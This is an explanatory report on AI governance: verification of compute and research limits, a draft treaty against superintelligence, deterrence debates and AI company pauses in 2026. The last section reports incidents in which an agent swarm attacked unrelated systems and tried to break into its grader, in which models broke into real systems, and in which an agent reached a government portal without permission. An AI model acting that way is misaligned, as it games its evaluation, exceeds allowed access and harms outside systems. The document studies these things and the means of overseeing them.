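Most people don't own eight H100s, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight in the world. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips applies only above roughly 760 H100s. Barnett also concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival states, which probably have enough hardware for it, and DeepSeek's record fits this conclusion.

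### Testing ideas at scale

Barnett's figures come from finished papers, so they leave out failed experiments, which can take far more compute than successful ones. They also leave out much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas do well in small tests and then disappoint. Other research has found that some of the most important innovations bring different gains in large training runs than in small ones. Someone with eight chips might therefore discover a promising method but be unable to tell whether it was worth using.

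The typical experiment also takes more compute than it used to. In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP. That would take eight H100s almost ten years, or a thousand about a month. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow research. They would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

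But researchers may be using more compute partly because they have it. With less, they could plan their experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that work on small machines. Barnett's sample also omits the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all work done after the main stage of training, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. The figures are good evidence that a cap on compute alone would leave much research possible, but not of how fast that research would advance the frontier.

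### Who would break the rules, and how inspectors might notice

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with its own hidden data centres and good security. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has the skills and is generally law-abiding, might continue forbidden work. Academics or small groups might continue out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

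Scher lists 28 measures against these, in four groups. Five of them might give governments more confidence that others are obeying, though they are not verification in the strict sense.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples | A precedent Scher cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants | The American stock-market regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 |
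| Organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic review of code, review of research before publication | Inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on the methods and data used in training, lists of models that chips may run | Software locks on films and music, which have a poor record |
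| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security at AI companies, limits on AI that can do AI research | An international agreement of 2013 to control exports of some hacking software |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best defence against secret projects. Both are well established and need no new technology. For companies that cooperate, Scher prefers automatic checks, in which an AI system would read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors need not see its commercial secrets. Inspectors could also check whether a large training run used any method unknown before the agreement. A new method would be a sign of forbidden research, wherever it took place, and the check might stop the violator from using it in the largest data centres.

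Inspections would be easier because few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher's estimates of their number range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. An agency could interview that many people and would know where most of them had worked. If thousands of them suddenly stopped publishing or changing jobs, that might be a warning, as the lack of publications was to Flyorov.

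Most companies and academics would probably stop the forbidden work if it became a crime, because companies would lose investors and few academics would risk prison. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to about 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure "speculative" and says it depends on whether people believe the ban would be enforced.

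Even the upper end of that range could matter a great deal. If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold each year, it drops tenfold in about two years. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10 per cent of today's level would stretch those two years to 21. Progress is probably less sensitive than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work and usually try the best ideas first. If it varies with the square root of effort instead, the same tenfold drop would take about seven years at 10 per cent of today's effort and 21 years at 1 per cent. Either delay would be well over the year or two that Amodei wants.

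However, an average like this can hide the most dangerous case, a government that orders the research itself. Criminal law deters companies and academics, but not such a government. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its work on biological weapons around the time it signed a treaty against them. If nearly everyone else stopped, a secret state project would have fewer published ideas to borrow, but it would also have less competition.

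Automating AI research could remove the advantage of having few people to watch. Today most AI research needs both human experts and compute. Once AI systems are good enough at research, a secret project would need only compute and a copy of a suitable model. Scher therefore considers hidden data centres the hardest problem, and proposes preventing such models from being built or, failing that, from spreading. One suggestion is to limit computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data. But programming is among the most valuable uses of AI models, so companies and their customers would give up a lot to comply. The limit would also do little about models that can already do research, particularly any whose weights people have downloaded.

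### The costs to privacy and free inquiry

Scher warns that governments could use such measures for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or spying on people. A whistleblower hotline poses little risk, but software that records everything a researcher does at work is much more intrusive, and so are sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for an illegal project. Some measures may also not work well. Scher includes lie detectors but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening staff, so an agency that relied on them could ruin innocent people's careers.

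Requiring review of AI research before publication would revive the dispute over cryptography. American law on nuclear weapons is a stricter precedent, because it treats their design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 a judge used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, when a newspaper published similar information, and no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. A law against publishing AI methods would cover a much larger field, and after the Bernstein case its opponents would certainly argue that code is speech.

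It would also be hard to define what the law covered. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. A method that makes training cheaper could help a hospital build a model to read scans or a laboratory build superintelligence. Safety researchers need to experiment on capable models and publish what goes wrong, and outsiders find faults that companies miss, much as Goldwasser says happens with codes. A narrow rule would protect more of this work but might miss a dangerous idea, while a broad one might drive away the people who could make AI safe. Researchers would also have to trust reviewers to predict what an idea will lead to, which even its inventor often can't do.

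For now, the heaviest burden would fall on perhaps tens of thousands of specialists, many of them well paid and able to move to other work. Whether people consider that a small sacrifice will depend on whether they think superintelligence could kill everyone. The burden would spread as AI took over the research, because inspectors would have to watch what people ask AI models to do. Scher thinks that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but one of the proposed measures would scan everything that users type into a model, along with all its answers. Companies already scan for some forbidden uses, and an automatic system could pass only suspicious cases to a human. Even so, an agency set up to monitor a few thousand laboratories would end up overseeing software that reads the private requests of hundreds of millions of people.

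## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher's study of research limits starts from a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose fifteen articles and explain their reasons for them. They fear superintelligence would kill everyone and want to stop anyone from building it until researchers can do so safely, which might take decades. They thought the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

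The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the treaty would count any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It aims to stop progress before AGI, because an AGI that could do AI research might quickly produce something far more capable.

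### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Each would have a veto. The Council would appoint the head of a technical agency that would track chips, approve training runs and decide which research to forbid. In an emergency the head could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

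Other countries would join as ordinary members. They could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, so the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for everybody. Scher and colleagues think any workable agreement has to reflect these two countries' lead in AI. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

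Members could own AI chips as long as inspectors monitored them. They would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though members could cut off this access too. The NPT offers a similar bargain over civil nuclear technology. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

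### What the thresholds would catch

The draft sets four main limits:

| What it covers | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 FLOP | Above this, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Above this, training is illegal |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Above this, training is illegal |
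| Chips in one place or one network | 16 H100-equivalents | Above this, the chips must be in a declared and monitored site |

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the agency all its code and data. Inspectors from both countries would check on site that the run used only methods on an approved list. The agency could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

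Companies had already gone well past the upper limit. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave room for better methods. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they had already built.

The limit on chips is there to make illegal training on hidden chips too slow to be practical. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit:

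10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume that developers would use shorter, less precise numbers to get about 2.5 times as much work from each chip. The next table uses the slower rate and an assumed 700 watts per chip. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

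| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 3 days | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |

In every row except the last, authorities would find the cluster before it could finish an illegal run. Clusters of 100,000 chips could break the limit within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The margins almost disappear at the paper's faster rate, at which a thousand chips would need 12 days, only two more than authorities would have to find them. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

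The largest runs would be far easier to catch. To perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a company would need about 290,000 H100s:

10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000

The chips alone would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. By Barnett's figures, companies trained frontier models in 2025 with about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so this run would be at least ten times larger. But a violator could pass the treaty's upper limit with far fewer chips. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek V3 could pass it in two weeks, and the roughly 760 that a Chinese company may still rent abroad under the American rule of November 2026 could pass it in about 38 days.

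A violator could also divide its chips among many small sites. If 63 groups of 16 chips worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they could finish an illegal training run in about a month. The treaty would count them as one cluster if they shared a fast connection or worked on the same task, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected. For this reason, the draft also forbids research on training models across scattered sites.

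### Why the limits would have to fall

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a fixed limit would allow a more capable model every year. To hold ability constant, the agency would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. After about two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 do today. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

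This is why the treaty needs limits on research as well as chips. If the limits cut research effort by 90%, it might take eight to 25 years before one chip could do the work of 16, depending on how much the drop in effort slows progress.

Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. If someone secretly discovered a similar method, the agency might lower its limits too late.

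Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a reasoning model can gain new abilities by working longer on each problem, without any new training. The draft lets people keep running old models because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That judgement now looks out of date, given the acceleration of AI research that alarmed Amodei in September 2026. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do substantial AI research, an agency has to control their use as well as their training. They call such controls more invasive and do not know how hard they would be to enforce.

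### Finding the chips

Owners would have to declare their clusters, and authorities would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can usually spot a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by its size, heat and electrical substations. A government might hide a cluster that large inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter. They are unsure whether outsiders could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. To find these smaller clusters, the police would rely more on informers, interviews and undercover operations.

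Smuggled chips are harder to trace because sales records would not show where they went. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months if the government gathered them in one place, though most are probably spread among many buyers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on detecting secret data centres, partly because many small sites may become able to work together as one. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras. Later, they might verify a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a quick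 reply shows that the chip is near the server. However, the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

If one member suspected another, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's order. The Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. This is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which stopping such an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The two countries would have to rely largely on their own spies and satellites, which the draft explicitly allows.

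### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart compare several ways to tell the difference:

| Method | How it works | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | The operator records every job, and inspectors run a sample again to see whether the record is true | It needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets |
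| Slow connections | Small groups of chips, perhaps 128 each, have fast links inside the group but only slow ones to the outside, enough to send answers but not to train together | Inspectors need physical access, and better methods of scattered training could weaken it |
| Guard processors | A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip checks its memory and controls which other chips it can exchange data with | Designing and testing one version would take up to two years, before anyone fitted it to existing chips |
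| Measuring power use | Inspectors look for patterns typical of training | A government could probably disguise them |

They think countries could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But most of the methods in their report need years of research first. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on making chips secure enough for remote monitoring, and expected the work to take another two to five years. Until then, their treaty has a crude but reliable fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors can check that they stay off.

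*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. The inspectors measured the neutrons from the missiles' warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem by limiting chips and arithmetic operations, which inspectors can count, instead of dangerous abilities. As a result, it would also forbid many harmless models.

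### What inspectors would learn

The transparency-security trade-off, which troubled Moscow in 1946 and Iran in 2026, applies to data centres too. Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says a rival checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can gather compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its research. Even a series of summary reports might show how often the company runs experiments. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

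Daley therefore thinks that better monitoring could make agreement harder. A government afraid of espionage would release less data. The other side would be less certain that the first was complying and would demand more access, which would increase the fear of espionage. Opponents at home could use any remaining doubt to argue that the whole treaty was impossible to verify.

Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed left out underground tests.

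His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give inspectors only the evidence they need to check compliance and to let the inspected country see what they have collected and kept. He says recent research has reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

The draft treaty does less to protect secrets. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site, military sites could have less intrusive checks, and the agency would have to protect confidential information. But the agency would have to pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering it. This may reassure both countries that the agency isn't hiding violations, but it would give each a great deal of information about the other's companies.

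### Sanctions, sabotage and force

For less urgent violations, the treaty would start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing and stop once the danger was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

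The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already written in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that governments will consider force whether or not a treaty mentions it, so it is better to agree on when they may use it. They cite actions against Iran as precedents: sanctions, the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed centrifuges, and the bombing of June 2025.

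Iran is a discouraging precedent for military strikes, because inspectors lost track of its uranium after the bombing. Chips would be at least as easy to move. Strikes might work better against a large training run, which needs its chips, power and cooling in one place, than against a stockpile of chips that a country could scatter beforehand.

The treaty would be hardest to enforce against its two leading members, the United States and China. The Council could not formally punish either country without that country's consent. The other could still attack on its own authority, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might well break its promise not to retaliate. Between these two countries, the treaty would therefore depend mainly on each side's fear of what the other might do.

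### Deterrence without a treaty

A better-known proposal relies on that fear from the start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build a system that could dominate it, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. If every government expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon arise anyway and suggesting how to make it more stable, not advocating attacks.

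Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM stops an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that it therefore doesn't matter if the victim can't tell who sabotaged its project. The most important red line they suggest is a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also want governments to say in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects, and to avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

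Monitoring a rival's progress may be the hardest part. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials despite years of US monitoring of Chinese AI. A government that counted chips might miss a new algorithm. It might also see chips bought for ordinary cloud services, suspect a secret project, and attack without cause. Each side would be tempted to strike first if it thought the other was about to attack. Arnold adds that spying to judge a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods.

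Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a government that stops its project loses it just as it would if the project were sabotaged. Suppose a government values winning at 10 and losing the project at 0. If the chance of sabotage is 90 per cent, it can expect 1 from racing and 0 from stopping, so it races. Rivals could change its mind by ensuring that each attack does it at least 1.2 worth of harm beyond the loss of the project, or by offering it something worth more than 1 for stopping. The draft treaty takes the second approach by letting members keep their chips and run existing models.

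Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if it fails to stop a project. The rival running the project would have to spend money protecting itself, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified everything and refused to talk, others would at least know its intentions. They also think laws and military threats can work without precise red lines. David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty, objects that AI might go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect this to take months or years.

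Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that a country which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies learn to protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could stop them only by threatening to use missiles. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather deter conflict by making AI systems and industries more resilient, without interrupting American progress. That might reduce the danger of war, but it would make the leading projects harder to stop.

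The treaty partly answers Arnold, because a limit of 10^24 FLOP is a much clearer red line than an approaching breakthrough, and inspectors could help prevent false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that deterrence would lead to verification within some years. Both plans would still need a government to believe its evidence and take a very dangerous step if the other side refused to stop.

### Objections to the treaty

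A government might sign the treaty and then build superintelligence in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that a large project needs many people and chips, so intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would probably notice it. The treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. When they wrote the draft, Scher and colleagues thought large secret data centres probably did not exist yet, and warned that delay would make them more likely. They admit that leaders might one day fear a covert project enough to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. They are also less confident about small groups working on entirely new kinds of AI with ordinary computers.

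Countries might also refuse to join, or leave later. Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join and stay. A member leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and surrender or disable all its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's departure from the NPT as a warning that these measures might not be enough. As an alternative, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. This would be a stronger guarantee than a promise, but both would have to trust that the switches were secure and that nobody would use them in an unrelated crisis.

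If neither of the two main powers wants to stop, the treaty can't begin. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would far exceed the risks governments accept from nuclear power. This argument depends on the estimate. A government that put the risk at one in 10,000, or expected to control superintelligence before its rivals, would see less reason to sign. Daley likewise thinks a country confident of a lasting lead would have no reason to accept monitoring.

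Critics also fear that the agency could become a tool of repression, because it would track researchers and watch what people do with computers. The authors concede the danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built superintelligence that it could control, one to ten people might end up with unprecedented power. They recommend narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. But the draft gives the final say to two governments, one of them already authoritarian, and the other members could not outvote them.

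A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines. The draft would allow AI built for specific purposes, and people could keep using existing general models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would still sacrifice useful abilities, hurt companies and financial markets, and end the American lead. They doubt that a short pause would be enough. Five years might reduce the risk substantially, they write, but nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve. Some AI companies hope to solve them faster by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy, while more capable ones would be more dangerous.

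### Reaching the treaty in stages

Because governments were not ready for the full treaty, Scher and colleagues describe one way to build up to it. They present it as an illustration, not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders declare some uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to attack power grids, banks, hospitals or elections with AI. Both countries begin tracking chips.
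2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other every year about their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They test inspections on each other's data centres and negotiate limits on training, chips and research.
4. They adopt the treaty and bring in other countries.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
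6. The world builds superintelligence once it has solved these problems.

The first two stages would reduce the chance of a surprise, though they would not stop anyone from building anything. Daley considers a rule close to the second stage, under which each country would have to declare its large training runs and let the other monitor them. He thinks both could want this if neither expected a small lead to last. He also wants joint tests of monitoring equipment before governments commit to positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban of 1996. AI is changing too fast to take that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

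## August to December 2026: companies pause, regulators act and governments talk

When Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025, they saw no political will to adopt it. A series of security failures then changed the mood. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for rules, the European Union could enforce its own, and the American and Chinese presidents were discussing AI in person. The case against control is that rivals will race because being first is worth so much. These months tested that argument, because companies, regulators and governments were all alarmed and all knew that their rivals were still working.

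### What caused the alarm

The incident that worried Amodei most involved Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

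Other companies had trouble too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal without permission in June.

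In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories did not ask their own employers to stop. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, commented that the plan would work only if countries carried it out together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

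### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that makes a model more likely to repeat what worked in its successful attempts at a task. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed this work on 1 October.

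OpenAI (2026) describes its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing whether anything can get out. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release.

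The September pause shows that a leading company can interrupt its largest training runs and resume them later. A government with authority over the company could order it to do the same. According to OpenAI, the pause was a response to a containment problem rather than to competitors, and 11 days was too short for safety research to catch up.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei published his call for a slowdown in mid-September. He thought earlier proposals for a pause, such as a well-known 2023 open letter, had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly.

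His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

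Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did, and evaluators have since started work there. It could not take the other two steps alone. Even the second needs government support, because some forms of coordination between rival companies could break the law.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that companies racing for customers and investors would make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows every company equally leaves the leader in front, as in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. The follower also benefits from such a rule in that model, but the leader's advantage is a reason for somebody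 else to write it.

The US and Chinese governments were less welcoming, and at first each treated a proposal to slow everyone down as a trick by the other. ChinaTechNews.com recounts that Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States.

### Anthropic's delay

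On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this as a first step towards rules that he wanted Congress to impose on every frontier company. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, the match between a model's aims and its developers' intentions. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects.

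Anthropic took two other steps. It paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. It also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on more capable AI. Pausing releases protects outsiders from people who would misuse a model, but it does not slow down a company using the model internally to build the next one, which the 14-day wait is meant to do.

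Unlike OpenAI in September, Anthropic was not reacting to a particular incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by the LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei says American companies' lead over Chinese models is no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If the lead is about seven months, Epoch AI's average, six weeks is about a fifth of it.

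Amodei also cites rivals as a reason for not going further. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they couldn't.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the strategy behind this. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract talented recruits and competitors copy those practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence.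 He thinks even the best practices in the industry fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

### Why six weeks might gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the training delay will barely change when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days' delay, which the group considers slightly too low.

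The forecasters use a computer model of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. They add a restriction to the model and measure how much it delays certain milestones. The inputs are uncertain, so the results vary widely, and the median is the middle result.

The delay comes out so short because Anthropic is putting off a training run while its research continues. A simplified calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows why this matters. While Anthropic waits, its researchers can go on using the best model they already have. Suppose the new model would make their research 6 per cent faster than the old one does. Getting it 42 days late then costs them 6 per cent of 42 days' progress:

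0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days

A bigger improvement would mean the delay set research back further. If the new model made research 50 per cent faster, the same six-week delay would set research back by 21 days.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discussed an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought anything from 1.3 to three times as fast was plausible and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. All the forecasters then expected AI to be able to take over AI research completely in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

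The same model gives longer delays for the waiting periods. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between training a much more capable model and using it to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
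| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
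| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

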